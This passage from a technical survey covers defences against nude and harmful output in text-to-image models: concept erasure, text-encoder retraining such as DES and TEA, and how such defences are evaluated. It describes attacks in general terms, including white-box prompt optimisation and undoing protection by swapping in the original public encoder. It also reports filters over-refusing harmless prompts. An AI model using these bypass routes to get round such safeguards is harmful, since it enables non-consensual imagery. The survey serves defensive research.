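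OPSD-Erase requires more computation than simpler methods because the model has to keep generating pictures during training. The developer must also choose a sensible safe prompt for each unwanted one, or the model may learn an unnatural or biased replacement. Zheng and colleagues tested only text prompts, not edits to uploaded photographs, and assumed that attackers would not retrain the model. They warn that their results should not be treated as comprehensive protection from misuse.

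### Flow-based models

Newer open-weight generators such as Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Z-Image use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity instead of noise. In the simplest version, training mixes a clean picture with noise along a straight line, and the velocity is the noise minus the picture. Suppose one number is 0.2 in the clean picture and 1.0 in the noise. Its velocity is 0.8, and halfway along the line it is 0.6. Moving back towards the clean picture by a tenth of the line's full length gives 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.52.

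ESD's loss compares noise predictions, but models such as Stable Diffusion 3 predict velocities, so ESD has to be adapted for them. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) does this by applying the same negative guidance to velocities and adding a loss that suppresses attention to the concept's tokens. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) had earlier called ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because it doesn't predict noise. OPSD-Erase needs little adaptation because it compares the pictures that result from each step, however the model calculates them.

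Erasure methods can also be hard to apply to networks with a different structure. UCE, MACE and OCE edit the key and value matrices of cross-attention layers, but FLUX has no separate layers of this kind. Sun, Yu and colleagues therefore applied OCE to some of FLUX's embedding layers, following an adaptation of UCE. MACE is harder to adapt because it depends on diffusion's denoising schedule. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) rules it out for autoregressive generators, which some hosted services now use.

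An adapted method can run without working well. Zheng and colleagues tried to erase seven I2P categories from Z-Image together. They used GenEval to test whether the model still drew the right objects, in the right colours and numbers, for harmless prompts.

| Method | Unsafe pictures | GenEval score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 12.2% | 61.2 |
| Adapted ESD | 1.3% | 14.5 |
| OPSD-Erase | 4.1% | 55.2 |

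The adapted ESD has the lowest rate of unsafe pictures because it leaves the model barely able to follow a prompt. It did much less damage when it erased only sexual content, with the model scoring 54.1 on GenEval, compared with 59.1 for OPSD-Erase. In that test, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 10.6% to 1.8% with ESD and to 1.1% with OPSD-Erase.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a developer could add to the list of erased concepts later. They edited Z-Image ten times in succession, each time erasing one more everyday object. After the last edit, a vision-language model found none of the ten objects in the test pictures, and the GenEval score was 61.6, about the same as before the first edit.

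In a small test on FLUX, Chatthee and colleagues erased Barack Obama, Van Gogh's style and Mickey Mouse. ESD left none of the targets recognisable to the classifiers, but it had a CMMD of 1,512 (lower is better) and substantially changed Donald Duck, who was not a target. UCE did much less damage, with a CMMD of 268, but left a third of the targets recognisable, including Mickey Mouse. Push–pull anchoring left 1% recognisable, with a CMMD of 240.

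## How do defences that retrain the text encoder work?

The denoiser receives a prompt only as embeddings, so a developer can leave the denoiser unchanged and retrain the text encoder to give a request for nudity much the same embeddings as a harmless request. The denoiser can still draw a nude, but ordinary words no longer make it do so.

### Why researchers edit the encoder

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) builds on experiments that traced which layers a visual attribute depends on. Attributes such as a painter's style depended mainly on the first layer of CLIP's text encoder but were spread over many layers of the denoiser, so editing the denoiser is more likely to damage something else. The encoder is also smaller and quicker to train, and many generators use the same encoder, so retraining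 it once can protect several of them.

Nudity is harder to locate in the text encoder than a style is. Lee and colleagues tested an existing method that edits one matrix in the encoder's first layer. It cut the share of unsafe pictures on 931 I2P prompts from 24.8% to 7.1%. A more aggressive edit of that layer cut the share to 0.75%, but the CLIP score fell from 0.310 to 0.187, so the model had largely stopped following prompts. Lee and colleagues suggest that nudity emerges from cues, such as posture and bare skin, that the encoder combines only in its later layers. Their own method changes the first layer's weights to bring the last layer's output closer to a training target.

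### Safe-CLIP

In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) retrained CLIP on matched pairs of safe and unsafe content. They took captions of everyday photographs, trained a language model to write an unsafe version of each, and generated pictures to go with the unsafe captions. This gave them 165,000 sets of two captions and two pictures, covering 20 kinds of harm from nudity to vandalism.

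Let T be the encoder in training and T₀ a frozen copy of the original. For an unsafe caption u and its safe counterpart s, two of the losses are:

redirect = −cos(T(u), T₀(s))

preserve = −cos(T(s), T₀(s))

One loss moves the unsafe caption's embedding to where the safe caption's embedding was before retraining, and a second keeps the safe caption's embedding in place. Further losses do the same by comparing captions with pictures.

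With the retrained encoder, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced unsafe images for 3.6% of the researchers' own unsafe captions, down from 26.2%. On I2P, a set of prompts from real users, the rate fell only from 35.7% to 22.2%. The I2P result is a better guide to ordinary use, because the same language model wrote both the training captions and the researchers' test captions.

Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) argued in *SafeR-CLIP* that Safe-CLIP damaged CLIP's general abilities because it used fixed targets. They instead redirected each unsafe concept to the closest safe one, which recovered up to 8% in image classification accuracy. The change made little difference in later tests of image generation, described below.

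### Adversarial training

Safe-CLIP learns from unsafe captions written in plain language, but an attacker can search for wording that the training never covered. Adversarial training includes that search in the training itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, applied it systematically to concept erasure and named their method AdvUnlearn. It solves two problems, one inside the other:

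choose the weights θ that minimise erase(θ, c\*) + γ retain(θ)

where c\* is the variant c′ of "nudity" that minimises attack(θ, c′)

The attack loss is small when the current model responds to c′ as the original model did to "nudity". In each round, the program finds the variant that best brings nudity back, then uses ESD's loss to update the weights and erase that variant. The next round searches again, against the updated model. The retain term penalises changes to the model's predictions for 243 harmless prompts, such as "a photo of" an everyday object.

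The next table shows why the method needs that term. The attack in these tests optimises prompts with access to the model's weights.

| Method | Part trained | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.2% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | Denoiser | 43.5% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.8% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.10 |
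| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.34 |

Adversarial training on the denoiser made attacks less successful but degraded the images. Adding the retain term restored most of the image quality but removed most of the protection. The method achieved both a fairly low attack success rate and a reasonable FID only when applied to the text encoder. Plain ESD applied to the text encoder stopped almost every attack, but it also ruined ordinary images, as its FID of 59 shows.

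The search makes training slow. Each round takes 79 seconds, so the 1,000 rounds take about 22 hours on one graphics card. Replacing the 30-step search with a single step cut each round to 12 seconds, but attacks then succeeded 28.9% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also put the finished encoder into other models without further training. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attack success rate fell from 95.7% to 16.2%. The encoder helped less in two community-made variants, where the rate fell from 90.1% to 61.3% and from 83.1% to 43.0%. It was also weaker against an attack that supplies a new embedding directly instead of searching for words. That attack succeeded 39.4% of the time.

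### Distorting Embedding Space

*Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, NeurIPS 2025) introduces Distorting Embedding Space (DES), which retrains the text encoder without searching for attacks. DES moves the embeddings of unsafe prompts much further from their original positions than Safe-CLIP does. Ahn and Jung expected that a large enough shift would also move the embeddings of adversarial prompts.

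DES first chooses a target for each unsafe prompt. It compares the prompt's embedding, u, with the embeddings of all the safe prompts in the training set and picks the least similar:

s\* = the safe embedding s with the lowest cos(u, s)

SafeR-CLIP makes the opposite choice. Ahn and Jung found that even these distant safe embeddings still had some similarity to n, the embedding of the word "nudity". They therefore subtract that direction, with a setting a for how much to subtract:

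t = s\* − a n/‖n‖

For a two-dimensional example, let n = (1, 0), a = 0.5 and u = (0.8, 0.6). Two safe prompts have the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.28, −0.96). Their cosines with u are 0.96 and −0.35, so DES picks the second, which has the lower cosine. Its cosine with "nudity" is still 0.28. Subtracting a·n = (0.5, 0) gives the target t = (−0.22, −0.96), whose cosine with "nudity" is −0.22.

DES then trains the encoder with three losses. A tilde marks an embedding from the encoder in training, and the other embeddings come from the original. The first loss moves unsafe prompts to their targets:

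L(unsafe) = average of 1 − cos(ũ, t)

Many of the same weights process safe prompts, so the second loss keeps those in place:

L(safe) = average of [1 − cos(s̃, s)] + [1 − cos(s̃ + a n/‖n‖, s)]

The first bracket compares the new embedding with the old one. The second does so after adding the nudity direction, which makes the loss larger for prompts unrelated to nudity. In the example, if neither embedding has moved yet, the second bracket is 0.11 for a safe prompt at (0, 1), at right angles to "nudity", and 0.04 for the ambiguous one at (0.6, 0.8). Training therefore constrains the embeddings of clearly safe prompts more than those of ambiguous ones.

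The third loss makes the word "nudity" meaningless by moving its embedding towards e₀, the embedding of an empty prompt:

L(nudity) = 1 − cos(ñ, e₀)

Ahn and Jung added it because some attacks extract the encoder's representation of nudity and combine it with a harmless prompt. After training, there is little left to extract. The total loss is

L = λ L(safe) + (1 − λ)[L(unsafe) + L(nudity)]

with λ = 0.3. The training data are 6,911 pairs of safe and sexual prompts from the collection made for the Latent Guard filter. Two passes through them take about 90 seconds for the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the finished encoder adds no time to image generation.

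None of the training prompts is adversarial, so Ahn and Jung checked whether the shift carries over to adversarial prompts by measuring their similarity to "nudity". The similarity was positive before training and negative afterwards.

### How well DES works

The next table gives their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first column of rates shows the average across four sets of ready-made adversarial prompts. The second shows the rate for the strongest white-box attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model.

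| Method | Ready-made attacks | Strongest white-box attack | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78.04% | 95.78% | 16.57 | 26.46 |
| Safe-CLIP | 37.28% | 77.46% | 17.49 | 25.73 |
| ESD | 15.40% | 60.56% | 17.75 | 25.30 |
| SalUn | 3.02% | 24.65% | 21.14 | 24.78 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.44% | 19.72% | 18.94 | 23.82 |
| DES | 0.52% | 18.31% | 15.44 | 25.52 |

On ordinary I2P prompts, DES also cut the number of exposed body parts that the NudeNet detector found in the model's pictures from 851 to 16. Fifteen of those 16 were feet, bellies or armpits.

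DES's lead over AdvUnlearn in stopping attacks is less certain than the table suggests. If the white-box test used 142 prompts, which would fit the percentages, 26 attacks succeeded against DES and 28 against AdvUnlearn. When other researchers retested both on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a similar mix of prompts, AdvUnlearn let through 0.4% and DES 1.0%. DES has a much clearer advantage in training time, taking a minute and a half compared with most of a day for AdvUnlearn.

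Unlike a rate of 0.5%, a rate of 18% means that an attacker who can run the defended encoder and test many wordings on it still finds one that works for nearly one prompt in five.

DES gave weaker protection on FLUX.1, a newer model with two text encoders, which Ahn and Jung retrained separately. The paper's abstract gives an attack success rate of 9.47%, but the four results in its main table average 8.86%. Without a defence, the rate was 56.38%. Training also took far longer. The larger encoder needed 160 minutes per pass through the data, partly because it did not fit in the graphics card's memory.

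Many fake nudes begin with a photograph, so Ahn and Jung also tested a version of Stable Diffusion that repaints part of an uploaded picture. Averaged over four kinds of attack, the share of results that NudeNet flagged as nude fell from 58.2% to 20.1% with DES, and to 22.1% with AdvUnlearn. NudeNet flagged 15.6% of the uploaded pictures before they were repainted. The test was small, apparently about 60 pictures, but the result is encouraging for a defence that acts only on the text. A photograph doesn't pass through the text encoder, so DES can't remove anything the photograph already shows.

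The first version of Ahn's *Distorting Embedding Space for Safety* (2025) made the trained model public in January 2025. The later conference version states that the work poses no risk that requires safeguards.

### Damage that FID and CLIP scores miss

DES seems to make slightly better pictures than the original model, as measured by FID. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, suspected that such scores overlook small errors, such as two vases instead of three. They used TIFA, in which a vision-language model answers questions about whether each picture has the objects, colours and numbers its prompt specified. The attack rates given below are averages over four sets of adversarial prompts and the sexual prompts from I2P.

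| Encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 | TIFA score (higher is better) | CLIP score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3 | 26.5 | 67.6% |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 22.3 | 38.1% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.7 | 22.4 | 35.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 23.9 | 0.4% |
| DES | 71.6 | 25.5 | 1.0% |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 26.4 | 1.2% |

DES lost 6% of the original TIFA score, and its score on questions about food fell from 84.1 to 71.1. AdvUnlearn lost 17%.

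Yousaf and colleagues argue that retraining causes the damage by moving embeddings closer together. They measure the spread, S, as the average squared distance of harmless prompts' embeddings from their mean. DES reduced S to 80% of its original value and AdvUnlearn to 72%. When embeddings are closer together, the denoiser has less information to distinguish "three dogs" from "two dogs". Retraining also changes which prompts have neighbouring embeddings, because a loss like DES's L(safe) has a separate term for each safe prompt and no term for the distances between them.

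The same paper proposes SAGE, which adds two terms to DES. One is max(0, S₀ − S), which penalises any fall in spread below the original value S₀. The other preserves the similarities between neighbouring prompts. Adding the spread term alone raised the TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than the correlation between spread and damage. With both terms, SAGE recovered most of what DES had lost, with almost no loss of protection.

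### TEA and newer models

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, set no fixed target for an unsafe prompt. They pair each of 50 prompts containing nudity with five safe ones, so that a nude in a garden might go with a woman in a summer dress in the same garden. A second small network, the discriminator, looks at each token's embedding and estimates the probability, D, that it came from an unsafe prompt. The two networks train in turns:

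discriminator loss = −log D(unsafe) − log[1 − D(safe)]

encoder loss = −0.5 log[1 − D(unsafe)] + [1 − cos(safe, original safe)]

The discriminator learns to distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable and keep safe embeddings near their original positions. The first part of the encoder's loss is 1.15 when the discriminator outputs D = 0.9 for an unsafe token, and falls to 0.35 at D = 0.5, where the discriminator does no better than chance.

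The method applies the discriminator to every token because the encoder's output for "garden" contains some information about "nude" when both words are in the prompt. When Farashah and colleagues applied the discriminator only to the explicit words, the success rate of one attack rose from 1.2% to 28.3%.

They also prove a bound on the remaining risk:

risk(unsafe prompts) ≤ risk(safe prompts) + d/2

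Here risk is the probability that a prompt leads to nudity. The term d/2 is the largest gap that any classifier from a suitably broad class can find between the rates at which it flags unsafe and safe embeddings. Suppose safe prompts lead to nudity 1% of the time, and the best classifier flags 8% of unsafe embeddings and 3% of safe ones. The gap is 5 percentage points, so unsafe prompts lead to nudity at most 6% of the time. But the bound applies only to unsafe prompts drawn from the same distribution as those used to measure d. Attackers look for unusual prompts, so the proof gives no guarantee against attacks, and the case for using TEA against them depends on experiments.

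The next table gives the average success rate of three sets of adversarial prompts.

| Model | No defence | SAFREE | DES | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 92.6% | 55.6% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 42.8% | 25.1% | 24.9% | 7.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 66.2% | – | 31.8% | 24.5% |

On the old model, TEA's advantage over DES is that it trains in about five seconds. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, TEA stopped far more attacks than DES but did more damage to ordinary pictures. Its FID was 11.0, compared with 8.9 for DES, and its CLIP score was 31.1, compared with 32.1. FLUX uses two of the same kinds of encoder, so Farashah and colleagues got their FLUX result without new training, by copying over the encoders they had already retrained.

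DES did much worse on FLUX here than in Ahn and Jung's own test, but the undefended rates also differ, so the two tests were not equally hard. The results also depend on the detector. Many of the FLUX pictures that NudeNet flagged after TEA showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. A vision-language model trained to assess safety flagged 0.3%, 0.8% and 16.5% of TEA's pictures on the three sets, while NudeNet flagged 12.2%, 13.2% and 48.1%. Farashah and colleagues did not run the vision-language model on DES's pictures, so TEA's lead on FLUX could be larger or smaller than NudeNet measured.

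TEA can also erase people. After it erased ten celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a face-recognition program identified them in under 1% of pictures. Recognition of 100 other celebrities fell from 89.8% to 82.6%. The program still found a face in at least 96.8% of the pictures of erased celebrities, so TEA mostly replaced their faces rather than leaving them out.

### Putting the old encoder back

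All these tests assume that the attacker keeps the retrained encoder. Even the white-box attacker reads the weights only to find a better prompt and never changes them. Farashah and colleagues state that their work does not cover attackers who modify the model.

A single retrained text encoder fits easily into many models, but this also makes it easy to remove. Someone who runs Stable Diffusion at home can replace it with the original encoder, which is publicly available, without any training, images or special hardware. The denoiser then receives embeddings from the encoder it was trained with, so it can generate whatever it could before.

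Undoing an edit to the denoiser takes further training, at least if the developer never releases an unedited version. In a new model with a safe text encoder, the user can remove the protection without training if the denoiser was trained with a standard encoder such as CLIP, because they can get the standard encoder elsewhere and swap it in. Lee and colleagues found that combining their encoder edit with erasure in the denoiser resisted attacks better than either alone. The combination would also leave some protection in place if a user replaced the encoder.

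On a hosted service, users can't replace the encoder. A retrained encoder adds no time to generating each picture, whereas most steering methods do. With DES or TEA, the provider can also retrain a small encoder within minutes when a new kind of attack appears.

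## How is the effectiveness of a defence measured?

Most papers test a defence by giving the model a fixed set of prompts and having an automatic detector count the harmful pictures. They then check that the model still draws ordinary things well. The choice of prompts, detector and detector threshold can change the same model's failure rate from 4% to 67%.

### A standard test, step by step

The best-known prompt set is I2P (inappropriate image prompts), which comes from *Safe Latent Diffusion*. It has 4,703 prompts in seven categories. Each prompt has scores from three automatic detectors, so researchers can pick the riskiest ones. Kil and colleagues, for example, used the 60 highest-scoring prompts in each category.

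The model generates a picture for each prompt, and a detector scores the picture. For nudity, the detector is usually NudeNet, which labels each body part it finds, such as "female breast" or "feet", and gives each label a confidence between 0 and 1. For other kinds of harm, many researchers use Q16, a CLIP-based detector that compares a picture with learned descriptions of inappropriate content.

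The researchers then choose a threshold and calculate the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = prompts with a picture that scores at or above the threshold / all prompts

Suppose a detector scores the pictures from five prompts at 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.45, four count as harmful and the attack success rate (ASR) is 80%, but at 0.8 only one does and the ASR is 20%. With the NudeNet detector, *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 0.45 for one comparison, while Kil and colleagues used 0.8 to offset the detector's false alarms.

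The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the number of pictures generated per prompt. If each picture independently has a 20% chance of being harmful, a test with one picture per prompt gives an ASR of about 20%. A test that generates five pictures per prompt and counts any harmful one as a success gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

### FID and CLIP score

To see whether the defence has damaged ordinary pictures, researchers generate thousands of them from harmless captions. FID compares these with a reference set. An image-recognition network first turns every picture into a list of numbers, called features. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average features of the two sets, and let C₁ and C₂ be their covariance matrices, which record how the features vary and how they vary together. Then

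FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this reduces to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. If one set has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the other has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

The CLIP score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of each picture and its caption, usually multiplied by 100. Some papers skip the multiplication, so 26.6 and 0.266 mean the same thing. The scale also depends on the version of CLIP, which is probably why the original Stable Diffusion scores about 26 in some papers and 31 in others.

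FID depends heavily on the reference set. Xiang and colleagues used it to measure realism, generating 30,000 pictures per model from captions in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 14.0 and the version that ESD had edited to remove nudity scored 13.6, so ESD seemed to do no damage. Kil and colleagues measured how much the defence changed the model's pictures. They used the undefended model's own pictures as the reference, so an unchanged model would score 0, and ESD scored 4.91.

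FID alone can also miss a problem that the CLIP score detects. In Xiang and colleagues' nudity tests, MACE had an FID of 12.8, which was better than the undefended model's, but its CLIP score fell from 26.6 to 24.2. Its images were statistically closer to real photographs but matched their captions less well.

### How the prompts change the answer

In *SACE*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a new concept-erasure method on Infinity-8B, an autoregressive image generator. They used NudeNet to check for nudity in two tests, one with all of I2P and the other with 285 adversarial prompts. They also asked 200 people to look at 100 pictures per model and say whether each contained nudity.

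| Test | No defence | With SACE | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 3.85% | 1.83% | 52% |
| Adversarial prompts | 67.37% | 44.56% | 34% |
| Human raters | 97.7% | 17.5% | 82% |

SACE's failure rate can accurately be reported as below 2% or as 44.56%, depending on which result is cited. Even the higher figure may underestimate how often a determined attacker would succeed, because the adversarial prompts were made for diffusion models and not for Infinity.

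Yang and colleagues attribute the low I2P figures to the small share of sexual prompts in the set. That share may be very small. For *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues had people relabel all 4,703 prompts, and the annotators put only 122 (2.6%) in the sexual category, compared with 17.7% under the original labels. They classed 36.3% as safe or irrelevant and 35.1% as copyright problems, a category that I2P doesn't have. Under the new labels, a model that generated nudity for every sexual prompt and no others would have an ASR of 2.6%.

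I2P is still useful despite the new labels, because its prompts often look innocent and a person who reads only the text may label a harmful one safe. But the new labels mean that an I2P result needs to be reported with the undefended model's score, and that nudity results from the full set aren't comparable with those from a selected subset.

### How the detector changes the answer

Jin and colleagues also tested detectors on 11,439 hand-labelled pictures from ten image generators. Q16 caught 41.0% of the harmful pictures and wrongly flagged 6.4% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, caught 86.4% and wrongly flagged 2.9%.

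A measured rate mixes both kinds of error:

measured rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose that a defence cuts the true share of harmful pictures from 30% to 5%. Q16 flags 41.0% of harmful pictures and 6.4% of harmless ones, so the measured share falls from 0.3 × 41.0% + 0.7 × 6.4% = 16.8% to 0.05 × 41.0% + 0.95 × 6.4% = 8.1%. The defence therefore appears to remove about half of the harmful pictures when it actually removes five sixths.

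Researchers could use this formula to correct their results if a detector made the same errors on every model, but defended models often produce strange pictures that confuse detectors. This happened with VisualErase, which trains the denoiser on nudes paired with copies that have clothes added. When Xiang and colleagues attacked the finished model with optimised prompts, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases (30.5%). Under a second attack, which works without text, it flagged 19.5%. The flagged pictures included male torsos, suits of armour, puppets and patches of blur.

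Xiang and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter test, which counts a picture only if it shows recognisable breasts or nipples, genitals, an anus or bare buttocks. A vision-language model answers two differently worded questions about the picture. Both answers must pass a threshold, and either the first answer's confidence must be especially high or NudeNet's must be at least 0.7. The evaluation is blind to which defence or attack produced the picture.

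| Model | Optimised prompts, NudeNet | Optimised prompts, strict test | Text-free attack, NudeNet | Text-free attack, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 39.8% | 100% | 42.4% |
| ESD | 76.1% | 5.6% | 86.4% | 39.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.2% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 44.9% |
| SalUn | 13.4% | 0.0% | 73.7% | 47.5% |
| STEREO | 25.4% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| VisualErase | 30.5% | 0.0% | 19.5% | 0.0% |

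Against optimised prompts, VisualErase does worse than three of its rivals on the NudeNet test but ties for first on the strict test. Its lead under the text-free attack is more convincing because it appears on both tests.

The strict test also has weaknesses. Xiang and colleagues chose its thresholds using 83 labelled pictures. On those pictures, it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 with recognisable nudity. It might do worse on pictures that weren't used to choose the thresholds. It also counts a blurred nude as a success for the defence, although a blurred fake nude of a real person could still humiliate them.

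Even the denominators can differ within a column. STEREO's 25.4% fits 36 successes in 142 cases, while VisualErase's 30.5% is 36 successes in 118.

### Grades instead of yes or no

Kil and colleagues argue against classifying images only as harmful or not, because the nudity detector NudeNet makes mistakes with swimwear and noise. They instead use a vision-language model to label each image as safe, a partial violation, a full violation or not relevant. In a nudity test, "not relevant" means that the image shows no recognisable person.

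Kil and colleagues' results for RECE, a closed-form weight edit related to UCE, show why relevance should be measured as well as violations. On 79 adversarial prompts, RECE produced no full violations, while their own method, example-based guidance, produced 2.5%. Counting only full violations would rank RECE first, even though 45.6% of its pictures were not relevant, compared with 1.3% for example-based guidance.

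Finer grades are harder to assign reliably. Kil and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label pictures in eight categories and kept the 328 pictures with at least three votes. The vision-language model chose the same label as most of the volunteers for 62.2% of these pictures. Agreement was highest for sexual content (83.7%) and lowest for harassment (45.0%). Overall agreement rose to 82.6% when the researchers merged "safe" with "partial violation".

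Their headline safety rate also counts partial violations as successes, though a provider with stricter rules might count them as failures. When a paper publishes the share of pictures with each label, readers can decide for themselves how to count partial violations.

### What 142 prompts can show

In the earlier comparison of retrained text encoders, the strongest white-box attack seemed to succeed on 26 of 142 prompts (18.3%) against DES and 28 (19.7%) against AdvUnlearn. Kil and colleagues confirm the size of the prompt set.

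A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. Calculated by a standard method, the interval is 12.8% to 25.5% for DES and 14.0% to 27.0% for AdvUnlearn, so the two overlap almost completely.

McNemar's test, which OpenAI used to compare its image models, would give DES its strongest result if only two prompts had different outcomes under the two defences and both favoured DES. Even if neither defence were better, two such prompts would favour the same defence half the time, just as two coin tosses match half the time, so no arrangement of the results could make the difference statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, researchers would need about 12,000 prompts for each defence if they used separate sets.

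A score of zero also doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. If that rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of no successes in 142 attempts is (1 − p)¹⁴². This falls to 5% when p is about 2.1%, so zero successes rule out higher rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At 2.1%, someone who made 100 such requests would have an 88% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture.

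An imperfect detector raises this limit. VisualErase had no successes in 118 cases on the strict test, which rules out a detected rate above 2.5%. But if the test catches only 79% of recognisable nudity, as it did on the 83 labelled pictures, the limit for the true rate is 2.5% / 0.79, or 3.2%.

The random starting noise adds further variation. In Kil and colleagues' main results, SAFREE has a safety rate of 87.3% on the 142 prompts. When they ran the test three times, the average was 90.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. Researchers who report a single run can easily mistake a difference of two or three points for progress.

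These intervals estimate how a defence would perform on more prompts of the same kind. They don't account for better attacks, which attackers might find by trying other kinds of prompts.

### Getting past the filters is not enough

Providers usually combine several defences, so Jin and colleagues tested a whole system. GPT-4o-mini checked each prompt, one of seven generators made the image, and a separate classifier checked the image. The researchers used five attack methods to rework 400 harmful prompts.

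On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one black-box attack got 57% of its prompts past both filters, but GPT-4o judged that only 8.25% of the prompts produced a harmful picture, and human annotators confirmed 8.00%. Rewording the prompts to remove suspicious words had probably often removed the harmful meaning too. Reporting only the bypass rate would make the attack look about seven times as successful as it was. OpenAI's tests avoid this problem by counting safe pictures separately from unsafe ones that reach the user.

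In all 35 combinations of attack and generator, the human annotators' figure was no higher than GPT-4o's. This would happen if the annotators checked only the pictures GPT-4o had flagged. If so, the human check removed false alarms but couldn't find harmful pictures GPT-4o had missed.

### Harmless requests

A filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so an evaluation also needs to measure over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. Jin and colleagues tested prompt filters on 3,750 harmful prompts, 2,000 adversarial ones and 10,000 harmless ones from real users of image generators.

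| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| OpenAI moderation | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| Google moderation | 75.9% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 76.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 86.7% | 28.7% |

GPT-4o caught the largest share of the harmful prompts but blocked more than half of the harmless ones. Adding a few labelled examples to its instructions nearly halved the false alarms and lowered its recall by only four points. Newer models may do better. Overall accuracy can be misleading. Llama Guard 3, another language model, flagged nothing and still scored 68%, because most of the prompts were harmless.

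Real users' requests make a better test than photo captions, which rarely mention bodies or violence. A harder test would add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as those for medical diagrams, classical nudes and war reporting.

Steering and concept erasure don't refuse requests, so over-suppression shows up in the pictures. Yang and colleagues counted sensitive body parts (genitals and breasts, including men's) and ordinary ones (feet, bellies, armpits and buttocks) in pictures that Infinity generated from I2P prompts. They wanted a defence to preserve the ordinary ones.

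| Model | Sensitive parts | Ordinary parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 282 | 529 | 811 |
| ESD-x | 77 | 176 | 253 |
| SACE | 71 | 375 | 446 |

SACE removed slightly more of the sensitive body parts than ESD-x did and kept twice as many of the ordinary ones. Many other papers report only the total number of body parts, which would make ESD-x look far better than SACE. ESD-x also raised Infinity's FID from 25.3 to 52.2, so some of the body parts probably disappeared because it made the images worse overall.

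### Neglected harms and different standards

Averages hide large differences between categories. Example-based guidance averages 73.6% on I2P, but its results range from 98.3% for sexual content to 46.7% for illegal activity. Prompt filters are uneven too. In Jin and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's moderation service caught 69.7% of sexual prompts, 15.6% of disinformation prompts and 11.6% of illegal activity prompts.

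Some categories have hardly been tested. Jin and colleagues' annotators found only 37 hateful prompts and 6 harassing ones in I2P, so a good score on its harassment prompts may be weak evidence that a defence prevents harassment. No I2P category covers sexual pictures of real people who haven't consented, although this is one of the main harms that defences are meant to prevent.

People also disagree about what is harmful. *Safe Latent Diffusion* offers four strength settings, partly because a professional artist and a four-year-old have different needs. Researchers disagree even about nudity. Yang and colleagues count a man's bare chest as sensitive and buttocks as ordinary, while Xiang and colleagues do the opposite.

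Differences between cultures are probably larger. A woman in swimwear, a religious figure or a political symbol may be unremarkable in one country and offensive or illegal in another. Kil and colleagues' volunteers were all literate in English, and the study reports their agreement by category but not by background. A majority vote can also hide the objections of the group that an image targets. To find out whether a defence works across cultures, researchers would need raters from several countries and separate results for each group.

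### Old test models

Many papers still use Stable Diffusion 1.4 because it makes their results comparable with earlier ones. But Kil and colleagues' I2P tests show that the rankings of defences can change on a newer model. The table gives each method's average safety rate when it suppressed one category at a time.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 35.0% | 41.2% |
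| UCE | 33.8% | 48.6% |
| RECE | 37.6% | 51.0% |
| SAFREE | 54.5% | 47.9% |
| Example-based guidance | 73.6% | 65.0% |

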